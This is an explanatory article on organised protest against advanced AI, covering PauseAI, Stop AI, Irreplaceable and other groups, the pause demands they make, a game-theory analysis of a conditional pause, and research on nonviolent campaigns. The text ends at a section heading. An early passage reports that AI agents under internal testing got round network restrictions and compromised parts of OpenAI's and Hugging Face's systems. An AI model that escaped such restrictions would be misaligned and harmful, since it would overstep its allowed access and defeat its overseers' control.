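# Protest against AI: strikes by researchers, boycotts, marches and what past movements suggest about their chances

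## What protest against AI is and who organises it

Protest against AI is organised public pressure to slow, redirect or stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence. It includes open letters, marches, boycotts, sit-ins and hunger strikes. Most of the groups behind it formed in 2023 or later. They direct their demands at governments and at the frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few rivals), which train the most capable general AI models.

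### What the companies are building, and why people object

These companies are best known for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but the models underneath also write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. Campaigners worry that this could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morgan (2026) defines as AI that would match humans at most cognitive tasks, and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass them. By late 2026 many protesters were focusing on a narrower target, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. In June 2026 two Anthropic staff members wrote that Claude already produced more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase and that the trend led towards RSI (Fortune, 2026). That September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,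 called a race towards RSI risky, but he also argued that making future AI safe will require more powerful AI (Fortune, 2026).

Some protesters fear that people will lose control of AI. A system far more capable than people, with goals that did not quite match theirs, might pursue those goals at humanity's expense, and nobody might be able to stop it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind acknowledged in 2023 that AI carries a risk of extinction on a par with pandemics or nuclear war. The worry became less abstract in July 2026, when AI agents under internal testing got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports.

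Other people protest over harms they can already see or expect soon. Students who occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington in August 2026 spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that technology companies pay for, according to Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future': Students Arrested in Protest of OpenAI's Lobby Office* (2026). The article also listed OpenAI's $200 million Pentagon contract among the complaints against the company. Military use is also an issue in protests at Anthropic. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* stated that the US military was already using Claude to pick strike targets.

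Data centres, the buildings that house the computers, have drawn climate activists and rural residents into the protests. A typical AI data centre needs as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest under construction may need twenty times that, according to International Energy Agency figures in Rim Country Gazette's *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* (2026). Resentment of concentrated power is common to all these protests. Irreplaceable, an American group, complains that a handful of executives in Northern California are trying to write the future of civilisation.

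These grievances can contradict one another. Hart-Landsberg, in *Artificial Intelligence*, opposes the technology from the left and sees little reason to believe that current models lead to AGI. He thinks talk of all-powerful machines helps the companies by making resistance look futile, whereas people who march to prevent extinction believe that talk. Even so, people at the same San Francisco march in July 2026 cited rents, job cuts, extinction and environmental damage, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race': Workers, students protest at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's US offices* (2026).

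### The pause letter and the groups that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how anyone would verify it. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, because their executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". Much of what later groups demand is meant to overcome this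 competition between companies.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in the same year and borrowed the letter's idea of a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems. PauseAI announced its first protest for 23 May 2023 at Microsoft in Brussels, to demand a summit that would arrange the pause. It has since grown into a network of national groups, though PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes set out the current demand, a pause that a binding international treaty would eventually secure. They call the pause an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. PauseAI's marches are meant to look mainstream and orderly and to show how many people care. Its code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey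 the law.

That last rule split the movement. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to use civil disobedience, which means breaking laws openly and non-violently to make a point. PauseAI's leaders would not allow it, and the two men founded Stop AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on both AGI and ASI. Its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported that police arrested about four of them at the most recent such protest, at Anthropic on 19 November 2026. The group says it is non-violent, and it expelled Kirchner in November 2025 after he allegedly struck its new leader. Since then, Morgan found, its organisers have talked less about extinction alone and more about surveillance,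 autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

ControlAI, which grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023, lobbies legislators and buys advertising instead of organising demonstrations, so the question of breaking the law hardly arises. Its staff have persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk.

Pull the Plug appeared in Britain in February 2026. Roger Hallam, a founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, announced its online launch, though its own *Let People Control AI* says a small group of ordinary people set it up. Pull the Plug demands regulation and democratic oversight of AI. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, its call for a march in December, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, pressure on public services and environmental damage, but does not mention extinction. The group describes itself as non-violent,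 which is a looser promise than PauseAI's because it does not rule out a blockade that is peaceful but illegal.

Stop the AI Race is the project of Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher. On its website, the group demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing the development of frontier models if every other major company credibly does the same. This conditional pause addresses Tegmark's problem, because no executive would have to stop alone. The group has mainly marched from one company's office to the next. At its September 2026 march, organisers also asked for a global treaty, urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and pressed San Francisco's mayor to declare a local AI emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

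Irreplaceable, launched in August 2026, is the newest of the main groups and has the broadest base. Its founders were climate activists, civil-rights leaders and national labour unions, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). It asks for "a say, a stake, a slowdown": public control over where AI gets used, an economy that does not serve only the companies, and a ban on systems that endanger humanity. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among its partners for a national walkout in October. Its published plan relies on coalitions, elections and angry town-hall meetings, and does not call for breaking the law.

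Opponents question how spontaneous some of the protest is. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable discloses no donors, offers organisers $2,000 a week and has a strategist who also works for the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It quotes the charge of "astroturfing", or faking a grassroots movement. Humans First, a self-described conservative group against data centres, faces a similar accusation in Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), which cites incorporation records that list Center for AI Safety staff as Humans First's first employees. Both articles are hostile, and Townhall's is openly partisan, but the staffing claims are specific enough to check. If they are true, they undercut any claim that these groups formed without outside help, but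 they would reveal little about whether the protesters are sincere.

Employees of AI companies have also begun to organise, including through a union at Google DeepMind. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In response, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait, and Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that the signatories included chief executives who could stop development themselves. Others suspected established companies of lobbying to keep competitors out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

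The most recent action is a hunger strike by Elliot Callender, who began posting daily updates from outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026 (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*). Writing on the strike's tenth day, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, saw a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

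| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | Fortune |
| 23 May 2023 | PauseAI protests at Microsoft in Brussels | PauseAI |
| 2024 | Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI | Transformer |
| February 2025 | Police arrest Stop AI members at OpenAI's doors | Transformer |
| September 2025 | Reichstadter and Trazzi begin hunger strikes in San Francisco and London | Morgan |
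| February 2026 | Protesters march past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta | Yeni Şafak |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Futurism |
| July 2026 | AI employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Axios |
| 10 August 2026 | Students occupy the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office | Common Dreams |
| 28 August 2026 | Irreplaceable launches | Protos |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic over safety | IBTimes UK |
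| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race marches to San Francisco City Hall | Africanews |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable leads a walkout across 50 US cities | KQED |
| 19 November 2026 | Protesters at Anthropic's stock-market debut demand a ban on RSI | IBTimes UK |
| 23 November 2026 | Callender starts reporting on his hunger strike at Anthropic | Davis |
| Late November 2026 | PauseAI's British group marches through London | Yeni Şafak |
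| 5 December 2026 | Date that Pull the Plug has set for a national march in London | Pull The Plug |

### Four terms

A campaign is a series of coordinated actions over months or years towards a stated goal. For example, Irreplaceable is campaigning for federal legislation by 2030, and its October walkout was one protest within that campaign.

Leverage is the harm a group can do to a decision-maker, or the benefit it can withhold, until the decision-maker meets a demand. Engineers at an AI company have leverage over it to the extent that it needs their work and cannot easily replace them. A passer-by who joins a march outside the company's office has almost none, though perhaps a little over a local politician who wants their vote.

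Elite allies are people with formal power, such as legislators, ministers or executives, who back a movement's demand. Senator Bernie Sanders became one in September 2026, when he said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

He was responding to a trigger event, a sudden public event that makes many people willing to act on an issue at once. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days in London, where two people had turned up to the first protest of PauseAI's British group in 2023. The sign-ups cannot all be attributed to the resignation, because stories about AI agents hacking companies were also in the news that fortnight.

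### Three ways protest can work

Protest can persuade the public. Someone who has never thought about AI may see a march or read about a hunger strike, look into the reasons and come to share the concern. Much depends on how people react to the message, and campaigners disagree about how frightening it should be. Stop AI once chanted that everyone was going to die, but Matthew Hall, who became its leader in 2025, thinks that people who get too scared shut down. A dispute within the group over softening the message preceded Kirchner's expulsion. Da Rui and Fournes stress that persuasion has a limit, because private worry, however widespread, puts almost no pressure on anyone until people organise.

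Protesters can also put pressure on a company without changing anyone's mind. An executive who thinks they are wrong may still give way if staff resign, customers cancel or a building permit stalls. The September appeal to employees to quit relies on this kind of pressure, as does blocking a doorway, on a much smaller scale. But a company that gives in alone may fall behind its rivals in the race Tegmark described, and the people with the most leverage may not want to use it. David Krueger, who founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns of AI risks, watched the November protest at Anthropic and doubted that it would move the staff, some of whom he said had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

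Protest can also put an issue on the political agenda, giving officials who already half agree a reason to act. Da Rui and Fournes describe a conference that PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. They argue that a politician in her position has heard the argument but needs a reason to use political capital on it, which constituents can supply. They use a checklist from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that politicians take notice of a movement because of its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets dates for the same approach. The group would build a base in 2026 and a coalition in 2027, make every candidate answer for AI in the 2028 elections, then push a new president and Congress to act within a hundred days.

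The Brussels story describes a single conversation and comes from an appeal for funds. Da Rui and Fournes themselves raise the objections that public opinion may have little influence on a decision of this kind, and that a mass movement may drift from its purpose or become partisan. Getting AI onto the agenda also doesn't determine what officials do about it. A legislator who feels pressed to act on AI can respond with a rule on electricity bills without restricting the training of new models.

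## Choosing a demand and finding who can grant it

A campaign that wants limits on training, rather than just a rule on electricity bills, has to ask someone who can impose those limits. At the end of 2026, campaigners were making five main demands, mostly to different people.

| Demand | Who could grant it | Could outsiders check compliance? | What that party would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | The heads of all the frontier AI companies | The promise, easily; the pause, only with inspectors inside each company | Almost nothing by promising; new products and perhaps a lead by pausing |
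| National freeze | Congress and the president | Fairly well, since large training runs need large data centres | Investment, stock-market gains and perhaps the lead over China |
| US-China treaty against superintelligence | The two governments | Only with shared inspections or control over chips | The chance of getting there first |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Congress, or each company for itself | Poorly, unless the rule says how much human involvement is enough | Faster research |
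| Limits on military use | Companies, the Pentagon or Congress | Poorly, because much military work is secret | Contracts and goodwill for a company; weapons for the Pentagon |

### What it would take to grant them

Stop the AI Race asks each company head for a brief promise to pause if every major rival does too. That condition makes the promise easy to make, and anyone can check whether a chief executive has made it. When PauseAI's British group helped lead more than 300 people through London in February 2026, it similarly asked company heads to support a pause publicly, which PauseAI (2026) called the first step towards binding international regulation. Companies would have to give up far more to carry out a pause, and it would be harder to check because a company can train a model without telling anyone outside.

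Congress could order a pause instead of waiting for promises. Irreplaceable wants it to halt all frontier development and has just launched a seven-figure campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The bill closest to this demand is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the terms. The bill would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Some reckless violations would carry up to 20 years in prison.

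Congress is far from having the votes for this. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every one of them backed the bill, overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Legislators would also be voting to slow an industry on which roughly 40% of the stock market now depends, according to an Axios estimate.

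The president can restrict access to a model without Congress. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had prompted the Anthropic restrictions. These measures affected access to finished models but not training. Still, they suggest that a campaign without a majority in Congress could seek support from the White House, though that support would be hard to win under Trump.

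Stop the AI Race has also appealed to heads of state. On 14 November about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI to ask Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate a ban on superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen the following week. enikos.gr's *Stop The AI Race* mentions a draft of such an agreement, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, had modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither government could rely on the other's word, so each would need a way to check compliance. More than two dozen researchers have proposed that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models, for perhaps ten years, and make "inference-only" chips that can practically only run existing models. Such chips would leave out certain operations that are needed for training but not for running a finished model. In Nautilus' *There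 is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the researchers argue that this could work because so few companies dominate the chip supply chain. The training chips already in data centres would still need some other control.

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) needs a definition before anyone can enforce it. At Anthropic's offices in November, some protesters held signs reading "Ban RSI" while others chanted "ASI is not a race, build it at a human pace", according to Africanews' *US: Protesters demand human control over AI after Anthropic's IPO*. The chant implies that somebody will build artificial superintelligence (ASI). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes AI that helps with development from full self-improvement, in which a system builds its successor with no human involved. Since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, an inspector would have to judge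 how much human direction is left.

Amodei's own proposal is easier to check. It would bar a company, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks that period is too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically.

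Limits on military use would not slow the training of new models, but they appeal to people who care little about superintelligence. Amodei wrote in June that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people might refuse. His company had already clashed with the Pentagon over military use and got into trouble with the administration, according to Financial Express (2026). A company that refuses such work risks losing it to a rival, so here too competition makes a demand aimed at one company harder to win.

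### The conditional pause as a game

A game with two companies shows why the condition matters. Each company chooses to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative and represent everything a company cares about, including profit and safety.

| Company A's payoff | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4 | 0 |
| A races | 3 | 2 |

Company B faces the same payoffs. Suppose A thinks B will pause with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above 2/3. Both companies prefer a joint pause to any other outcome, yet each will race if it thinks the other has, say, a 60% chance of pausing. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

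Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take the whole market. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the actual race.

Protest can bring about a pause more easily in the assurance game, where it only has to convince each company that its rival will pause. Public promises from company heads might be enough. Protest could also make racing less attractive through resignations, lost customers or stalled permits. If a racing company loses 1 point this way, the probability of a rival's pause that it needs before pausing itself falls from 2/3 to 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma, promises alone don't work, because a company that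 believes its rival will pause still does better by racing, with 5 points instead of 4. A loss of 1 point would not be enough either, since racing alone would still earn 4 points, the same as the joint pause. A loss of 1.5 points would turn the dilemma into an assurance game in which each company pauses if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

It also matters which companies have to stop. Suppose a campaign forces only Anthropic to stop. In the assurance game, OpenAI would then do best to stop too, getting 4 points instead of 3, but in the prisoner's dilemma it would keep racing and get 5.

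Verification helps in both games. If A can see at once that B is cheating, A can go back to racing and get 2 instead of 0, while B gets 2 instead of 5. Neither can then gain by racing while the other pauses, so the choice is between 4 each and 2 each. Imperfect detection can also be enough. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* before it gains anything, cheating on a rival who pauses yields 5 − 3*q* on average, which is less than 4 when *q* is above 1/3.

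The real race has more than two players. If a company has four rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all four do is about 66%, just short of the 2/3 the company needs in the assurance game. Outsiders also can't tell which game executives think they are playing. An executive who says "we would stop if they did" may mean it, but one who plans to keep racing after rivals stop would say the same thing, hoping to get them to stop.

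*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes checking on companies by giving outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own. American competition law makes it awkward for companies to make such commitments jointly, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. A company that decides on its own to pause under public pressure runs little risk. But the mutual commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating that would make a joint pause hold would also prove that an agreement exists. A law requiring companies to stop would largely remove this problem, so campaigners who start with the company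 heads may end up needing Congress anyway.

### What the company heads have answered

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has come closest to endorsing a collective pause. When a Bloomberg journalist raised the idea in January 2026, he said, "I think so." PauseAI counts him as a supporter in principle. His answer did not cover what would trigger a pause, who would verify it or when it would end. Financial Express reported in July that the companies had not directly responded to Stop the AI Race.

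Anthropic gave more detail in June, in an essay that Felstead quotes. It wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a credible pause needs rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The marchers' banners carry nearly the same demand, but the marchers want a commitment to pause, and Anthropic stated only an expectation.

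Then, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and he thinks it can be safe. He would rather "pace" development. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and a regulator could block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. The two statements may be compatible if Anthropic would join a verified pause but does not expect or want one, though campaigners still don't have the promise they are asking for.

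Amodei does give campaigners an argument for a pause now. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models are strong enough, and he believes one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the demand is better timed now than when the Future of Life Institute first made it.

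Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in July that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, and The Next Web quotes him as saying that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". A promise that depends on every major company agreeing would fail if he alone refused.

### Which legislators back a pause

Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, are still the best-known supporters in Congress. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who introduced the House bill with Casar, said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should top the Democratic agenda on "day 1". William Lawrence, newly elected in Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local data centres and also called for a pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New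 Congress* (2026).

Others want milder measures. Representative Ro Khanna of California has called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members from both parties, wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reworking a bill to require audits of recursive self-improvement, possibly without her Republican co-author. AP also reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development. Outside Congress, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote to the companies in September, asking them to set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing AI development (New York State Assembly, 2026).

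A pause has less support in Europe. In the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont agrees with PauseAI. In Britain, the parliamentarians who signed ControlAI's statement accept that AI carries a risk of extinction, but that does not mean they support a pause. PauseAI complained in February that the British government had not even opened a consultation on new legislation.

### If one country stops alone

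Opponents most often object that a pause in one country helps its rivals. Trump said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Axios notes that Chinese models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap with American ones. Anthropic warned in a June essay that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the original nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

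Many campaigners concede part of this. Da Rui and Fournes agree that pausing alone is not a long-term answer, which is why PauseAI wants a treaty. The Sanders-Casar bill is more exposed to the objection because its pause would begin in the United States while the new department worked with the State Department on international agreements. Casar acknowledged the criticism, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and argued that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for law over voluntary commitments, but it doesn't address what China would do.

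How much a country would lose from a national pause depends partly on how far ahead it is. Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If so, it could pause for less time than its lead and stay ahead, but a pause with no end date might eventually use up that lead. Chip exports also affect the lead, and Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. Lau and colleagues report that American officials had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May but none had shipped, and that members of both parties now want tighter controls. None of this makes a treaty likely. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and if each believes that winning alone is the best outcome, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and a treaty would need inspections from the start.

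### Refusals and wrong laws

Companies may also refuse. None paused after the 2023 letter, and far more money is at stake now. Even when a company makes encouraging statements, it may not act on them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions".

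Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this story, but it suggests that companies listen to people they want to hire, who are rarely the people protesting outside. Campaigners can also use an executive's public promise, even if the executive didn't mean it. Irreplaceable used quotations from Amodei and Altman to advertise its October walkout.

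Legislators may respond to public pressure by passing the wrong law. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that covered federal permits and electricity costs but not AI training. Tighter safety rules could go wrong too. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, fear that approving models one by one would give dangerous development official endorsement, since nobody can reliably tell what a model might do later.

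Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's director, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good legislation. But under the Sanders-Casar bill, the pause would last until the new department was ready. An administration that disliked the department could prolong the pause by delaying staffing, but it would more likely press Congress to drop the whole scheme.

### One demand or many

Campaigners also have to decide how much to ask for at once. The writer Robin Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because he admired its single, conditional demand. He says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march about "AI BAD". Da Rui and Fournes likewise think that a movement cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. Irreplaceable has made broader demands, and its walkout reached 50 cities, whereas about 400 people came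 to the July march. The comparison is weak evidence about the demands, because Irreplaceable also had paid organisers and large partner organisations.

Protesters who share a demand can still send different messages. Marchers in July also carried signs reading "Stop slop" and "AI is a weapon of mass destruction", and Financial Express reported calls to restrict all new training, which goes well beyond a conditional pause. Irreplaceable tries to combine the two approaches by using one slogan, "Freeze AI Now", for complaints about jobs, surveillance and climate. Its partners can agree on the slogan for different reasons, but the coalition will be harder to hold together if Congress offers one of them what it wants without a freeze.

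## How often nonviolent campaigns succeed, and why

The best-known figures on how often campaigns succeed come from two American political scientists, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who found that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about twice as often as armed ones. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), Chenoweth began a fellowship at Harvard in 2006 suspecting that only force had ever achieved major political change. A workshop prompted Chenoweth to test that belief, which nobody had done systematically, and the two researchers spent the next two years collecting cases.

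### What Chenoweth and Stephan counted

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article that Stephan and Chenoweth later expanded into a book, covers 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. To be included, a campaign needed recognisable leaders and a series of connected actions, which ruled out spontaneous riots. It also needed a very large aim, such as overthrowing a government, ending a foreign occupation or winning independence for a territory. Stephan and Chenoweth kept about ten campaigns that fitted none of these categories, but left out social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement.

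The researchers found nonviolent campaigns by reading the literature on civil resistance, checking each case against other sources and asking experts what they had missed. They took most of the violent campaigns from a list of civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths each. Campaigns counted as nonviolent if they were mainly or entirely peaceful, and as violent if they committed a significant amount of violence.

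A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated aim within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. A campaign that won major concessions but not its full aim was a "limited success". The rest were failures, including any campaign still going in 2006. By these rules, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded and 26% of the violent ones did. The ratio is 2.04, which just about justifies the claim in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) that nonviolent campaigns were "more than twice as effective".

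### Why peaceful campaigns might do better

Chenoweth and Stephan argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones mainly because more people take part. People can join a boycott or a march without learning to fight, going into hiding or being willing to kill, so peaceful campaigns can recruit more widely. A larger campaign can better survive arrests, try more tactics and disrupt more of daily life.

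It may also win over some of the people who keep a government running. In the 2008 analysis, defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. The researchers counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders, not desertions by individual soldiers. They expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more of these defections than violent ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilian officials may have changed sides in some of the others, as happened in much of Eastern Europe in 1989.

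Varied tactics matter because a government can learn to handle any one of them. Chenoweth told PolicyCast, a Harvard podcast, that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests succeed on their own. The research covers nonviolent resistance, which also includes strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey. A government that can wait for a march to finish may not be able to wait out a port strike.

Finally, when the police or army attack a campaign that stays peaceful, the attack is harder to justify. Stephan and Chenoweth call the result "backfire", in which repression turns the public, foreign governments and some of the ruler's own supporters against the ruler. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as armed ones to succeed fully. But among nonviolent campaigns alone, a crackdown made no detectable difference to the outcome. Peaceful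 campaigns seem to withstand repression better than armed ones, but they don't seem to benefit from it.

### The 3.5% rule

Chenoweth later compared campaigns by the share of the population that took part in their largest event, and found that none had failed after reaching 3.5%. Transcend Media Service's *The ‘3.5% Rule’* lists the People Power movement in the Philippines, Estonia's Singing Revolution and Georgia's Rose Revolution among the campaigns that reached this share. In Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), one organiser said the figure had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

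A record without failures is weaker evidence than it sounds when few campaigns have reached the threshold. If ten campaigns had reached it and each had a 26% chance of failing, all ten would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The 3.5% rule has exceptions. Chenoweth's *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, first published in 2020, reports that Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, lists a second exception, in Brunei in 1962. Chenoweth calls the rule a tendency rather than a law, and thinks that momentum, organisation, strategic leadership and staying power probably matter as much as size.

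Campaigns can also win without mobilizing 3.5% of the population. Chenoweth found that most successful mass nonviolent movements never reached that share, although a Harvard Kennedy School web page describes the 3.5% rule as an observation that most of them did.

In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 11.9 million people. The "No Kings" protests against President Trump drew about 5 million people in June 2025, perhaps 7 million that October and a claimed 8 million in March 2026, according to The Connector's *Why the 3.5% Rule is the Wrong Metric for The Defiance*. The largest of those figures is 2.4% of the population. The march on the San Francisco AI companies in July 2026 had about 400 people and would have had to be about 30,000 times bigger to reach 3.5%.

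Even if an AI campaign got 12 million people onto the streets with free buses and celebrity appearances, it might lack wider support. In the historical cases, a crowd of that relative size usually had a much larger body of support behind it. Chenoweth compares the crowd to the tip of an iceberg in a passage reproduced by Commons Library, an archive for campaigners. Chenoweth also warns that chasing the threshold without building wider support guarantees nothing.

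What people do after the march also matters. A few days after the October 2025 protests, Chenoweth said in Kawasaki's *How Civil Resistance Can Save Democracy with Erica Chenoweth* that one huge day of protest can be an impressive show of opinion. Chenoweth was struck that this one followed several earlier days of mass protest and a growing number of smaller events. If 12 million people marched against AI on a Saturday and returned to work on Monday, the companies could keep training models. Legislators might be more worried, but they would want to know whether the marchers would still care at the next election.

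Smaller groups can sometimes achieve more. According to The Connector, organisers in Minnesota pushed back federal immigration agents in the winter of 2026 with far less than 3.5% of the population taking part, because they had built up the capacity to act. This is one writer's reading of one case, but the campaign's aim was closer to changing a policy than to bringing down a government.

### Why success has become rarer

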